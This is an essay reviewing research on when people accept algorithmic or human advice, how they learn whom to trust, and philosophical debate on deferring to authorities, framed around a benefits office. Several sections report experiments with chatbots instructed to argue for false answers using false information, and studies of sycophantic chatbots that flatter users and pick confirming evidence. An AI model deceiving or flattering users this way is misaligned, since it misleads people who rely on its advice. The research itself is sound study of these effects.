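| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' places in the charts | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whether one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing a person's weight, second experiment | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Specialists did not predict this result. Logg and colleagues gave 119 researchers, recruited largely through a society for the study of judgement and decision-making, a description of the task about strangers and asked them to predict what participants had done. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the human advice 0.14 more weight.

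In the second weight-guessing experiment, the human adviser was a single other participant. Anyone who assumed the algorithm was built on plenty of data had reason to prefer it to one stranger's guess, so this result may partly reflect how much information people thought the advice was based on. A third group chose between the two advisers directly, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm.

Participants still gave too little weight to both kinds of advice. Logg and colleagues note that people should generally average their own answer with advice from one randomly chosen person, giving the advice a weight of 0.5, but that they typically give it only 0.30 to 0.35. The advice in the first experiment was the average of several hundred guesses, so it deserved a weight above 0.5. The algorithm label therefore brought people closer to the right weight, and this made their answers more accurate because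 the advice was nearly perfect. Bad advice with the same label would presumably have done more harm than bad advice attributed to "other people".

People's preference for algorithmic advice weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

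### How both results can be true

The two papers made different comparisons, and a person can prefer a machine's judgement to other people's while preferring her own to both. A participant who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and other people's advice 0.30 shows appreciation, but she still gives more than half the weight to her own first answer. If she had to stake her pay entirely on the algorithm or entirely on herself, she might well choose herself, and a researcher who saw only that choice would call her averse.

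The studies also differed in what participants had seen the algorithm do. Participants in the label experiments never saw it make a mistake. Neither did some of Dietvorst's participants, and Logg and colleagues point out that those who had seen no forecasts at all chose the model more often than the human. The two papers' results therefore largely agree for people without experience of the algorithm, yet Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Seeing errors does not always put people off, either. Logg and colleagues mention work from the 1990s in which participants still preferred a computer's arguments about logic problems after seeing it err.

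The choice of task explains less of the disagreement between these two papers than one might expect. Logg's participants favoured the algorithm even when judging songs and romantic attraction, where taste matters most, while Dietvorst's turned against a model that ranked states by air traffic. But the papers cover only a few tasks, and the wider literature suggests the kind of decision matters a great deal.

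### Capability and personal treatment

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, propose that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not require personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer a human. To test this, they combined 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision. Among these, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and sorting large sets of data, and to resist it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

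Researchers usually express such comparisons as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.63 to −0.37). If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 64 per cent of the time. With a *d* of 0.27, the AI's rating would be higher about 58 per cent of the time.

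The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* breaks the results down further. These figures leave out eight extreme results:

| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment needed? | Average *d* (95% confidence interval) | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 (0.17 to 0.37) | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 (−0.54 to −0.32) | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 (−0.47 to −0.25) | −0.87 to 0.15 |
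| No | No | −0.47 (−0.64 to −0.31) | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The pattern supports the idea that people require both conditions. When one condition fails, *d* falls by about 0.7. If the two effects added up, *d* would be about −1.2 when both fail, but it is −0.36, no worse than when only one fails. The researchers also tried describing decisions by how analytical or emotional they are, as popular accounts often do, but no combination that included either measure predicted appreciation.

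The prediction intervals in the last column estimate the range in which the results of four out of five new studies would fall. Even where both conditions hold, that range includes some aversion, so a benefits office could not assume that its staff or claimants would welcome a system just because the task seemed technical and impersonal.

The account describes what people perceive, and they can be wrong about what a system can do or what a task requires. A claimant who wants an official to assess his back pain may believe that only a person will notice what is unusual about him. That belief may be sound if the official asks questions that the form omits, but less so if she only reads the form.

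Appreciation was also stronger for physical robots than for software, and in experiments where each participant judged either a human or an AI, but not both. It was stronger in countries with low unemployment, while aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. Lu told MIT that unemployment matters because people who worry about being replaced by AI are less likely to embrace it. That is plausible, but countries with low unemployment differ from others in many ways, and comparing national averages cannot show which difference is responsible.

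People showed more appreciation for AI when researchers measured their attitudes than when they measured their behaviour. So if an office surveys claimants about a new scoring system, fewer of them will probably choose it than their answers suggest.

### Judging advice and acting on it

Another meta-analysis found a similar difference, according to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*. People who had to decide whether to take advice generally preferred it from a human, while people who only evaluated it showed no significant preference between human and AI output. For example, people were more willing to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but rated an AI's plan just as highly when they did not have to follow it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance.

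Results may also conflict because some participants have more at stake than others. A claimant deciding whether to accept a letter refusing him a benefit has his income at stake, while a volunteer who rates the letter does not. Most people who fill in online questionnaires about AI are closer to the volunteer.

The summary recommends human advisers for sensitive, high-stakes matters such as healthcare, and AI for routine ones. This is good advice for a firm that wants people to accept its recommendations. Whether it is good for patients depends on who gives the better recommendations, because more patients will follow bad advice if they trust the adviser.

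Reluctance to accept AI may be shrinking. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 results from 136 studies of more than 119,000 people and report "a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI". Their measure of acceptance mixes attitudes with behaviour. The decrease may have arisen because researchers in later years tested better systems or chose different tasks, rather than because the same people changed their minds. Li and colleagues also list a synthesis by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela of 440 results from 172 studies, which examines how consumers' responses to AI vary over time and with the name researchers give the technology. The two reviews appeared at about the same time and probably share many experiments, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than their totals suggest.

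Averages can also hide a split. *In Praise of Computation* reports preliminary findings in which people who were simply asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings divided about equally. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not. Such a population has no preference on average, but an agency that used only officials or only scoring systems would go against the wishes of about half the people.

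### What makes people accept a machine's judgement

If people dislike a model because they cannot correct it, a little control might make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to forecast pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to choose between the model's unaltered forecasts and their own, 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 73 per cent among those who could overrule ten of its 20 forecasts, and 76 per cent among those who could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles.

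How much people could adjust the model's forecasts hardly affected whether they chose it. In a second study, with 816 participants, 47 per cent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71, 71 and 68 per cent when they could adjust them by ten, five or two percentiles. Two percentiles is much smaller than the model's average error of 17.5, so the chance to correct its errors does not explain why more people chose it.

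A third study, with 818 participants, tested whether the effect persisted after feedback. After a first round of forecasts, participants learned how far off they had been and chose a method for a second round. More than 80 per cent in every group chose to use the model in some form, most often with adjustments. In the second round, those who adjusted it within a limit of ten percentiles had an average error of 17.9, compared with 20.3 for those who adjusted it freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. The error was 18.2 for those who used the model unaltered, so the limited adjustments did no measurable harm. Participants chose their own methods, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But participants whom the researchers had offered only the limited option also did better than those who could choose free adjustment.

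In the paper's supplementary studies, some participants could use a model's forecasts and others could use another person's, and both sources had the same stated average error. Letting participants adjust the forecasts raised use of the model from 46 to 69 per cent and use of the person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent. The gains were about the same size, so much of what looks like aversion to algorithms seems to be reluctance to hand a decision over to anyone. Participants were also far more willing to use the model than the person's forecasts, which is consistent with the label experiments.

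Other interventions work too, though usually less well. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, combined 89 results from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce aversion and found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm had the largest effect, 0.55. They consider two such changes promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

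Neither of these helps an official tell a good recommendation from a bad one, so an office should find out how accurate a system is before trying to make staff like it. Allowing small adjustments is also risky, because an official who can move a score by two points may feel responsible for the decision without being able to prevent a serious error.

### From a label to a system in daily use

A label experiment shows what people expect of algorithms, or of other people, before they know anything about the particular adviser. Those expectations matter when an office introduces a system, and for claimants who deal with it only once. An official who has used the system for a year can judge it by the hundreds of files she has seen it handle instead of by the word "algorithm". She also knows which colleagues ignore it and whether her manager asks questions when she ignores it too.

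The 2015 experiments are closer to daily use because participants saw results, but only for ten or 15 forecasts, each followed immediately by the right answer. Officials rarely get feedback like that. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the errors, and a benefits office usually doesn't discover most of its wrong decisions. Its staff may therefore stay comfortable with a poor system for years, or turn against a good one because a single mistake was reported in the newspapers.

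Nearly all of this evidence is also older than the chatbots that people now consult. Both of Dietvorst's papers and Logg's experiments appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the supplement to the 2025 meta-analysis lists no article later than 2022. The meta-analysis did include studies of robots and voice assistants, but in the experiments described above the machine typically supplied a number or a ranking, with no conversation. A chatbot asks about the user's circumstances, gives reasons and rewrites its answer on request. If people feel that it treats them as individuals, one of the two conditions for appreciation will be easier to meet, even in areas such as therapy where they used to resist AI. The account may therefore hold up while the list of tasks for which people want a human goes out of date. A 2026 comparison of chatbot and human advisers offers newer evidence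 on how people choose between them.

An office could test how much its staff rely on a system by hiding the score on a random sample of claims and comparing those decisions with ones made when the score was visible. The difference would show how much the score changes their decisions, whatever they think of algorithms. To learn whether staff treat the score differently from human advice, the office would also need to show them a colleague's recommendation on some claims, and check that the colleague was about as accurate as the system.

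## How people learn whom to rely on

An official may use a scoring system on hundreds of files over a year without learning how often it is right. She would need to find out the correct answer in enough cases to rule out luck, and to know whether the system was to blame when a decision went wrong. People who lack this information judge advisers by how confident and fluent they sound and whether they agree, which can be misleading.

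### What a track record requires

A small sample is weak evidence of which adviser is more reliable. Suppose the official learns the right answer on ten claims and uses them to compare the system, which is right on 80 per cent of all claims, with a colleague who is right on 70 per cent. If their errors are independent, the colleague will do at least as well as the system on those ten claims about 40 per cent of the time. Over 100 claims, that would happen only about 6 per cent of the time. To judge each adviser separately on physical conditions and on mental health, she needs a large sample of each kind of claim.

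She also has to attribute errors correctly. When a tribunal overturns a refusal, the system may have scored the claim badly, a clerk may have entered the wrong figure, or the claimant may have brought a medical letter nobody had seen before. Only a bad score counts against the system. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that outcomes in ordinary life often come too late to learn from, as with dietary advice, or depend on much besides the advice, as with job applications. In disputes about history or relationships, they may never come.

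Substitutes for feedback can help people judge advisers. Jones and colleagues describe a 2000 experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and learned to tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback. Each adviser gave a best guess and a range. An adviser who dates the signing of the US constitution to between 1100 and 2020 doesn't know the answer, and anyone with a rough idea of American history can see that 1450 is wrong. But a confident tone is informative only if the adviser is right more often when sounding confident, and a chatbot can write a fluent paragraph for either answer to a question.

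### Five conversations with an adviser

Jones and colleagues tested whether people can judge a chatbot's reliability from conversation alone. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The questions were hard, and students in the first two experiments got 49 per cent right.

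Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. On the first four, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer. The adviser was usually a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer and to use false information if necessary. Participants knew only that the adviser "may not always be correct".

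The table shows the percentage of participants who ended up with the adviser's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each answer? | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: chatbot (123 students) | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2: chatbot (128 students) | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3: chatbot (203 students) | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
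| 3: chatbot (same 203) | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 3: one-line hint (217 students) | Yes | 25 | – | 6 |
| 3: one-line hint (same 217) | No | 19 | – | 16 |
| 4: chatbot (140 adults) | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4: another participant (123 adults) | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback, because the researchers assigned it at random. Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation followed the previously reliable chatbot far more often than the unreliable one, 67 per cent against 21. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the reliable chatbot and 48 per cent for the unreliable one. That gap could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the chatbots' records made any difference to those participants.

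The fifth question in Experiment 3 was one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence, so the 67 per cent who followed the adviser gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Their choice was understandable, because 45 per cent of the answers that participants across the study gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong, while the adviser had just been right four times out of four. People who rely on an adviser with a good record can still be misled by its rare mistakes.

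In Experiment 1, 61 per cent followed an adviser after seeing it go wrong four times out of four, although participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. This is harder to excuse. These participants had little idea of the answer, and the researchers estimated that about 40 per cent of people in the experiment would have switched by chance. But on a question with two options, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

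### Noticing an error and blaming the adviser

Participants without feedback noticed some falsehoods. On the first four questions of Experiment 3, the chatbot persuaded them 81 per cent of the time when it argued for a true answer and 48 per cent when it argued for a false one. Yet on the fifth question they treated a chatbot that had argued for four false answers much like one that had argued for four true ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. An official may likewise overrule a score she thinks absurd and trust the next one as much as before.

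Even with feedback, participants could not tell why an adviser was wrong. In Experiment 1, those advised by the always-wrong chatbot gave an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 to the likelihood that it had made honest errors, and 5.9 to the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them. Whether an adviser is mistaken or deceptive matters outside the laboratory, because one who is ignorant of physics may still be good on history, while one instructed to mislead deserves suspicion on every subject.

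Several of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected participants without feedback to pick up enough clues to adjust their reliance. They had also expected a good record to raise reliance more in conversation than with a bare hint. With feedback, a good record raised reliance by 46 percentage points in conversation and by 19 with hints, but the difference between the two effects was not significant in their planned test, which compared odds. Reliance tended to be high from the first conversation and to fall when feedback revealed mistakes, and they found no good evidence that it grows as an adviser proves itself.

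The researchers had also hoped that true answers would be easier to argue for than false ones. In the first two experiments, true answers had no such advantage on the fifth question. When the researchers pooled conversations from all four experiments, they estimated that arguing for the true answer gave a chatbot an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90 per cent confident in their first answer, but only about one point with people who were 50 per cent confident. This is discouraging, since people mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure of.

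Feedback does not guarantee that people learn how much to trust an adviser, either. In a stock-prediction experiment described by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, participants met financial advisers who performed better than chance, at chance or worse than chance. They followed the advice more than its quality warranted, even after several encounters with each adviser. The researchers attributed this to optimistic initial expectations and to confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes.

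### Chatbots against human advisers

In Experiment 4, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83 per cent of the time when the adviser was a chatbot and 65 per cent when it was another person. These figures cover all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, participants ended up with the chatbot's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 50 per cent.

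The human advisers were other participants, not doctors or welfare advisers. They knew no more about the questions than the people they advised, and had to defend a side the researchers picked at random, which about half the time contradicted their own first answer. Their messages were roughly a quarter as long as the chatbot's. When they defended a right answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall), compared with 5 per cent for the chatbot.

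The result also differs from the label experiments of the previous decade, in which the advice was the same and only the description of its source varied. Here participants were told only that they were talking to "an advisor", whether it was a chatbot or a person. Nearly all those who talked to the chatbot recognised it as an AI. Those who talked to a person could only guess, and their guess made little difference to how often they followed the advice. The chatbot's advantage therefore probably came mostly from what it wrote. A good record made people rely more on chatbots but had no measurable effect on how much they relied on human advisers. Perhaps participants learned that the human had been right but could see from the explanation that he did not know why.

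The first three experiments used students at one American university, with an average age of about 21, and nobody earned more for a right answer. Experiment 4 recruited older adults online but gave all of them feedback, so it can't confirm that people outside a university fail to calibrate without feedback. Ordinary chatbots also usually make mistakes by accident, not because they were instructed to defend a falsehood. The percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often people follow a chatbot's everyday errors.

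The researchers also arranged the first four questions so that each participant had been wrong on half of them and the adviser disagreed on half. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge the adviser's quality, although people sometimes can outside the experiment.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose an official deciding yes-or-no claims on her own is right on a share *p* of them, an adviser is right on a share *q*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) of cases. If she is right on 70 per cent of claims, she will agree with an adviser who is right on 80 per cent in 62 claims out of 100, and with one who is right on 60 per cent in 54. She agrees more often with the better adviser, but a 20-point gap in accuracy produces only an eight-point gap in agreement. If she is right only half the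 time, she will agree with every adviser on half the claims, regardless of the adviser's accuracy.

Suppose a person judges 100 claims and is right on 70. An adviser who repeats her opinions agrees with her on all 100 and is also right on 70. If she ranks advisers by how often they agree with her, this one comes first despite never correcting her mistakes.

It can also make her too confident. When the independent adviser who is right 80 per cent of the time agrees with her, she is right in 56 cases out of 62, so her confidence should rise from 70 to 90 per cent. When the echo agrees, her confidence should stay at 70 per cent. If she mistakes the echo for that independent adviser and counts two replies from it as separate opinions, she will be about 97 per cent sure of answers that are right 70 per cent of the time.

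Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, extend this argument to chatbots that supply evidence as well as opinions. Sycophancy here means a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users and flatter them. By Bayes' rule, a person who learns a new fact should multiply her belief in each hypothesis by the probability of that fact if the hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to one. If the facts are a fair sample of the world, repeating this leads her towards the hypothesis that predicts the world best. But a sycophantic chatbot picks facts that fit the hypothesis she has just told it. She takes them for a fair sample and becomes surer of that hypothesis, whatever it was. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over the hypotheses people might start with, beliefs after such an exchange are the same as before. This happens even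 to a user who is neither vain nor biased, if she doesn't know how the chatbot chose its facts.

They tested the idea on 557 people with a classic puzzle, in which participants try to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "increasing by two" can't tell from 8, 10, 12 that the guess is wrong, because that sequence fits both the guess and the rule. Seeing 2, 8, 14 would reveal the mistake, because it fits the rule but not the guess. A chatbot supplied new sequences over three rounds. Among participants who gave a final answer, 29.5 per cent found the rule when the sequences came from a prepared random list, compared with 5.9 per cent when the chatbot had no special instructions about which sequences to show.

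This comparison was exploratory. In a planned comparison, 14.1 per cent of participants found the rule when a chatbot picked sequences to refute their guesses, against 8.4 per cent when it picked sequences to confirm them, a difference that could be due to chance. With a chatbot instructed to praise participants' thinking, 11.8 per cent found the rule, so the ordinary chatbot's choice of examples seems to have hindered people more than its compliments did.

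### Whether flattery wins trust

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants had more confidence in a sycophantic model's ability and integrity than in a less agreeable one's. Professionals may also trust AI more when it agrees with them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) report in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when these matched their own judgement.

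Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery. They instructed an "objective" version of an OpenAI model to put accuracy before agreement, a second version to be mildly sycophantic and a third to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7 per cent. Then 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions, and 198 others used one for feedback on emails they had written.

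Participants rated the objective version of the chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic and agreed with users' stated views 71.7 per cent of the time on a set of questions about language research. So a developer who judges a chatbot by user ratings has a reason to keep some sycophancy, but not to add more. The choice of version made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were, so the study shows a bias in people's ratings but not that the bias harmed them.

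In Jones and colleagues' conversations, flattery in the chatbot's first message was the only tactic that predicted whether it would win the participant over. This is a correlation, and flattery is evidently not essential. GPT-5, the chatbot in Experiment 4, was still very persuasive, though it flattered people in 8 per cent of comparable conversations, compared with 40 per cent for the older GPT-4.5.

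People don't always choose the adviser who agrees with their decision, however. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, 121 people completed a questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for work. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the first recommended the party because going would show the friend that she cared. The second recommended it because going would strengthen her reputation. The third recommended staying at home because looking after a friendship also means not overextending oneself. When asked which chatbot they would go to for advice, participants chose the third kind, which matched their values but not their decision, 40 per cent of the time. They chose the kind that matched both 31 per cent of the time, and the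 kind that matched only their decision 29 per cent.

This suggests that people don't simply prefer agreement, but it doesn't show that they prefer to be contradicted. Two of the three chatbots recommended the option that participants' values favoured, and together they received 60 per cent of the choices. Participants may also have found the dissenting chatbot more interesting to consult because it was the only one to offer a different recommendation. Its lead disappeared when participants chose chatbots to help with new tasks, and they became warier of using any. They declined all three in 12 per cent of choices about consulting a chatbot and in 38 per cent of choices about letting one act for them. The experiment measured preferences and had no right answers, so it can't show whether the dissenting chatbot would have improved anyone's decisions.

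### When a machine corrects the adviser

A client who can't check advice may still see someone else correct it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser at first failed to notice. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI tool that found it, or an AI tool monitoring the conversation flagged it without being asked. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

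Participants who saw a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. The researchers had expected the AI to gain some of the trust the adviser lost, and its involvement to reduce that loss, but they found no significant evidence of either effect. The AI's presence alone did not measurably harm advisers, so the loss of trust came from the mistake.

Some of this is reasonable, because the mistake was evidence about the adviser. The AI's correction was also evidence of its competence, but participants who already expected software to know the course rules would have learned little from seeing it apply them. The AI never made a mistake and each participant saw only one session, so none of them could compare how often the adviser and the AI were right. The sample was also too small to rule out modest effects. But advisers who lose trust even when someone catches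 their mistake in time have a motive to hide corrections from clients. If they do, clients lose one of the few clues they have about whom to rely on.

### Explanations, stated accuracy and thinking first

Designers have tried several ways to help people who lack feedback. One is to explain the advice, which helps when the explanation makes the advice easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. If a scoring system points to the line in a letter where a consultant wrote that a claimant can't walk 50 metres, the official can check it in a minute. Checking a list of 40 weighted factors could take her as much effort as deciding the claim herself.

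When an AI's confidence is displayed next to each recommendation, an official who sees "90 per cent sure" still needs to know whether the system is right nine times in ten when it displays that figure. She can learn this only from the outcomes of past recommendations, or from somebody who has them. In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from human experts, algorithms and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but did not use their advice more. When told how accurate the sources were, they relied more on the more accurate ones, whatever their type.

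The wording of such information can matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants in a medical task either the percentage of an AI's recommendations that were right or the percentage that were wrong. They report that emphasising the risk of error helped protect people's decisions from the AI's biases. But an official can't tell from a single percentage, however it is worded, which recommendations to doubt.

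Another approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but that people tended to dislike the versions that worked best. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forms of forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among participants who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. Jones and colleagues found that the same trait made people easier to persuade, so forcing may help least the people who need it most. They also found that people's self-reported expertise did not make them harder to persuade.

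The choice of question also affects how much people over-rely on AI. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI tool set out its plan and then produced a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Looking for assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort, and doing both worked no better than that alone. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, so an office that asked its staff which prompt to adopt would probably have picked the less effective one.

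The official does not learn from any of these remedies whether she was right. Her office could mix test claims into her ordinary work and show her the correct answer after each one. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, four rounds of feedback considerably changed how much people relied on advisers, but each adviser was either always right or always wrong. To distinguish an adviser who is right on 80 per cent of claims from one who is right on 70 per cent, she would need running totals over a hundred claims or more. Someone who uses a chatbot at home can try a rougher test by asking it about a subject she knows well, though good answers on that subject are only weak evidence that its advice on her tax return is good.

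## The argument against blind deference

Suppose the official does keep running totals, and after several hundred claims they show that the scoring system is right 80 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent. She opens a file and concludes that the claimant qualifies, but the system recommends refusal. Some philosophers think she should adopt the system's answer and set her own reasons aside. Others think she should treat its answer as a strong reason and weigh it with her own. Hardly anyone defends blind deference, meaning deference that no evidence about the case or the decision-maker could interrupt, but critics say the first group ends up recommending it.

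### The case for setting one's own reasons aside

The idea comes from political philosophy. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that a person normally has authority over others if they would comply better with the reasons that already apply to them by following that person's directives than by deciding for themselves. Those directives replace the reasons they would otherwise weigh. A driver who accepts the authority of traffic law stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing his hurry against the price of a ticket.

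Linda Zagzebski extended this account from actions to beliefs in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her view, which philosophers call preemption, an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons rather than be added to them. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains that the person is still aware of her own reasons but no longer counts them towards her conclusion. Zagzebski thinks a person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing him than by working the question out herself. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), Zagzebski wrote that judging conscientiously means using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth.

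The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. Raz imagined someone who makes up her own mind first and then gives an authority's answer some extra weight whenever it differs from hers. Her error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where the extra weight changes her mind, but stays at her own higher rate in the rest. She can do as well as the authority only by following it every time. In the earlier example of a hundred claims, an official who followed the system in three out of four disagreements, regardless of the merits, would get 77.5 right on average instead of 80.

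Zagzebski also compares people with rats. In some experiments, a light flashes green 75 per cent of the time and red otherwise, and the task is to predict the next flash. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time. People tend to choose green on 75 per cent of trials, so they are right only 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

Lackey, who rejects preemption, gives an example that makes it attractive. Someone knows she is bad at recognising sexism and that a colleague is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's judgement against her own, her prejudices may also affect how she weighs them. An official who knows she underrates claims for depression has a similar reason to stop arguing with a better assessor.

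### What agreement and disagreement reveal

Raz's argument assumes that the official has no other relevant information, but she knows whether the system agrees with her. When it does, she should be 90 per cent confident, as already shown. When they disagree, the system is right in only 24 cases out of 38, or 63 per cent. If she replaced her judgement completely with the system's, she would always be 80 per cent confident, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree.

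Keren's *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* defends preemption but rejects the track-record argument for it. In Raz's example, a person must either sell some shares or keep them, but someone deciding what to believe can also suspend judgement. If the official believes the system only when it agrees with her, and otherwise suspends judgement, she forms 62 beliefs, of which six are false. If she always believes it, she forms 100, of which 20 are false. Suspending judgement on the other 38 claims therefore means giving up 24 true beliefs to avoid 14 false ones, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to be wrong than to be undecided.

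A benefits office can't leave claims undecided for good, but it can ask for another medical report. Keren also notes that Raz's argument needs assumptions about how bad different mistakes are, such as that selling wrongly is as bad as keeping wrongly. In the earlier example where a wrongful refusal was five times as bad as a wrongful payment, refusing required 83 per cent confidence, so the system's record alone never justified a refusal. If the same accuracy figures hold for recommendations to refuse, an official who also used her own judgement would refuse when she agreed with the recommendation and pay when she didn't. Her judgement is worse than the system's, but it helps her decide when to act on the system's advice.

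### Evidence the expert has already used

These calculations assume that the official and the system make independent errors, but often they will not, because both rely on the same medical letter. Constantin and Grundmann start from this kind of overlap in *Epistemic Authority*, a newer defence of preemption. They argue that an authority's belief usually gives a layperson good reason to think that someone better qualified has already evaluated her evidence, so she would count it twice if she added it again.

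They compare the authority's judgement to what philosophers call an undercutting defeater, a fact that stops a piece of evidence from supporting a conclusion. For example, someone sees widgets that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are, no matter how vivid the colour.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann turns this into an argument with two premises. The first is that if a layperson combines an expert's judgement with evidence the expert has already considered, her conclusion will differ at least slightly from the expert's. The second is that if it differs, it is probably irrational, because the expert is better at weighing that evidence. He limits the argument to cases where the layperson has no reason to believe that she has evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying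 on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence rationally permits more than one answer.

With these limits the argument is persuasive, but it covers fewer cases than the word "authority" suggests. An official who has met the claimant often has information that the scoring system lacks. Jäger's survey *Epistemic Authority* (2022) retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining why. Bocheński followed him. Like most laypeople dealing with an expert, he could not tell whether the instructor had considered his calculations.

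Preemptionists have also argued that a question falls outside an expert's authority once a layperson has an equally good way of answering it. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. She may trust her eyes, because seeing whether a comet is there takes no training in astronomy. Jäger objects that the same reasoning would oddly strip the astronomer of authority if the layperson did see the comet and so confirmed the prediction. His point counts against this way of defining an authority's domain, but looking at the sky is still sound advice.

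### Outrageous advice and bad authorities

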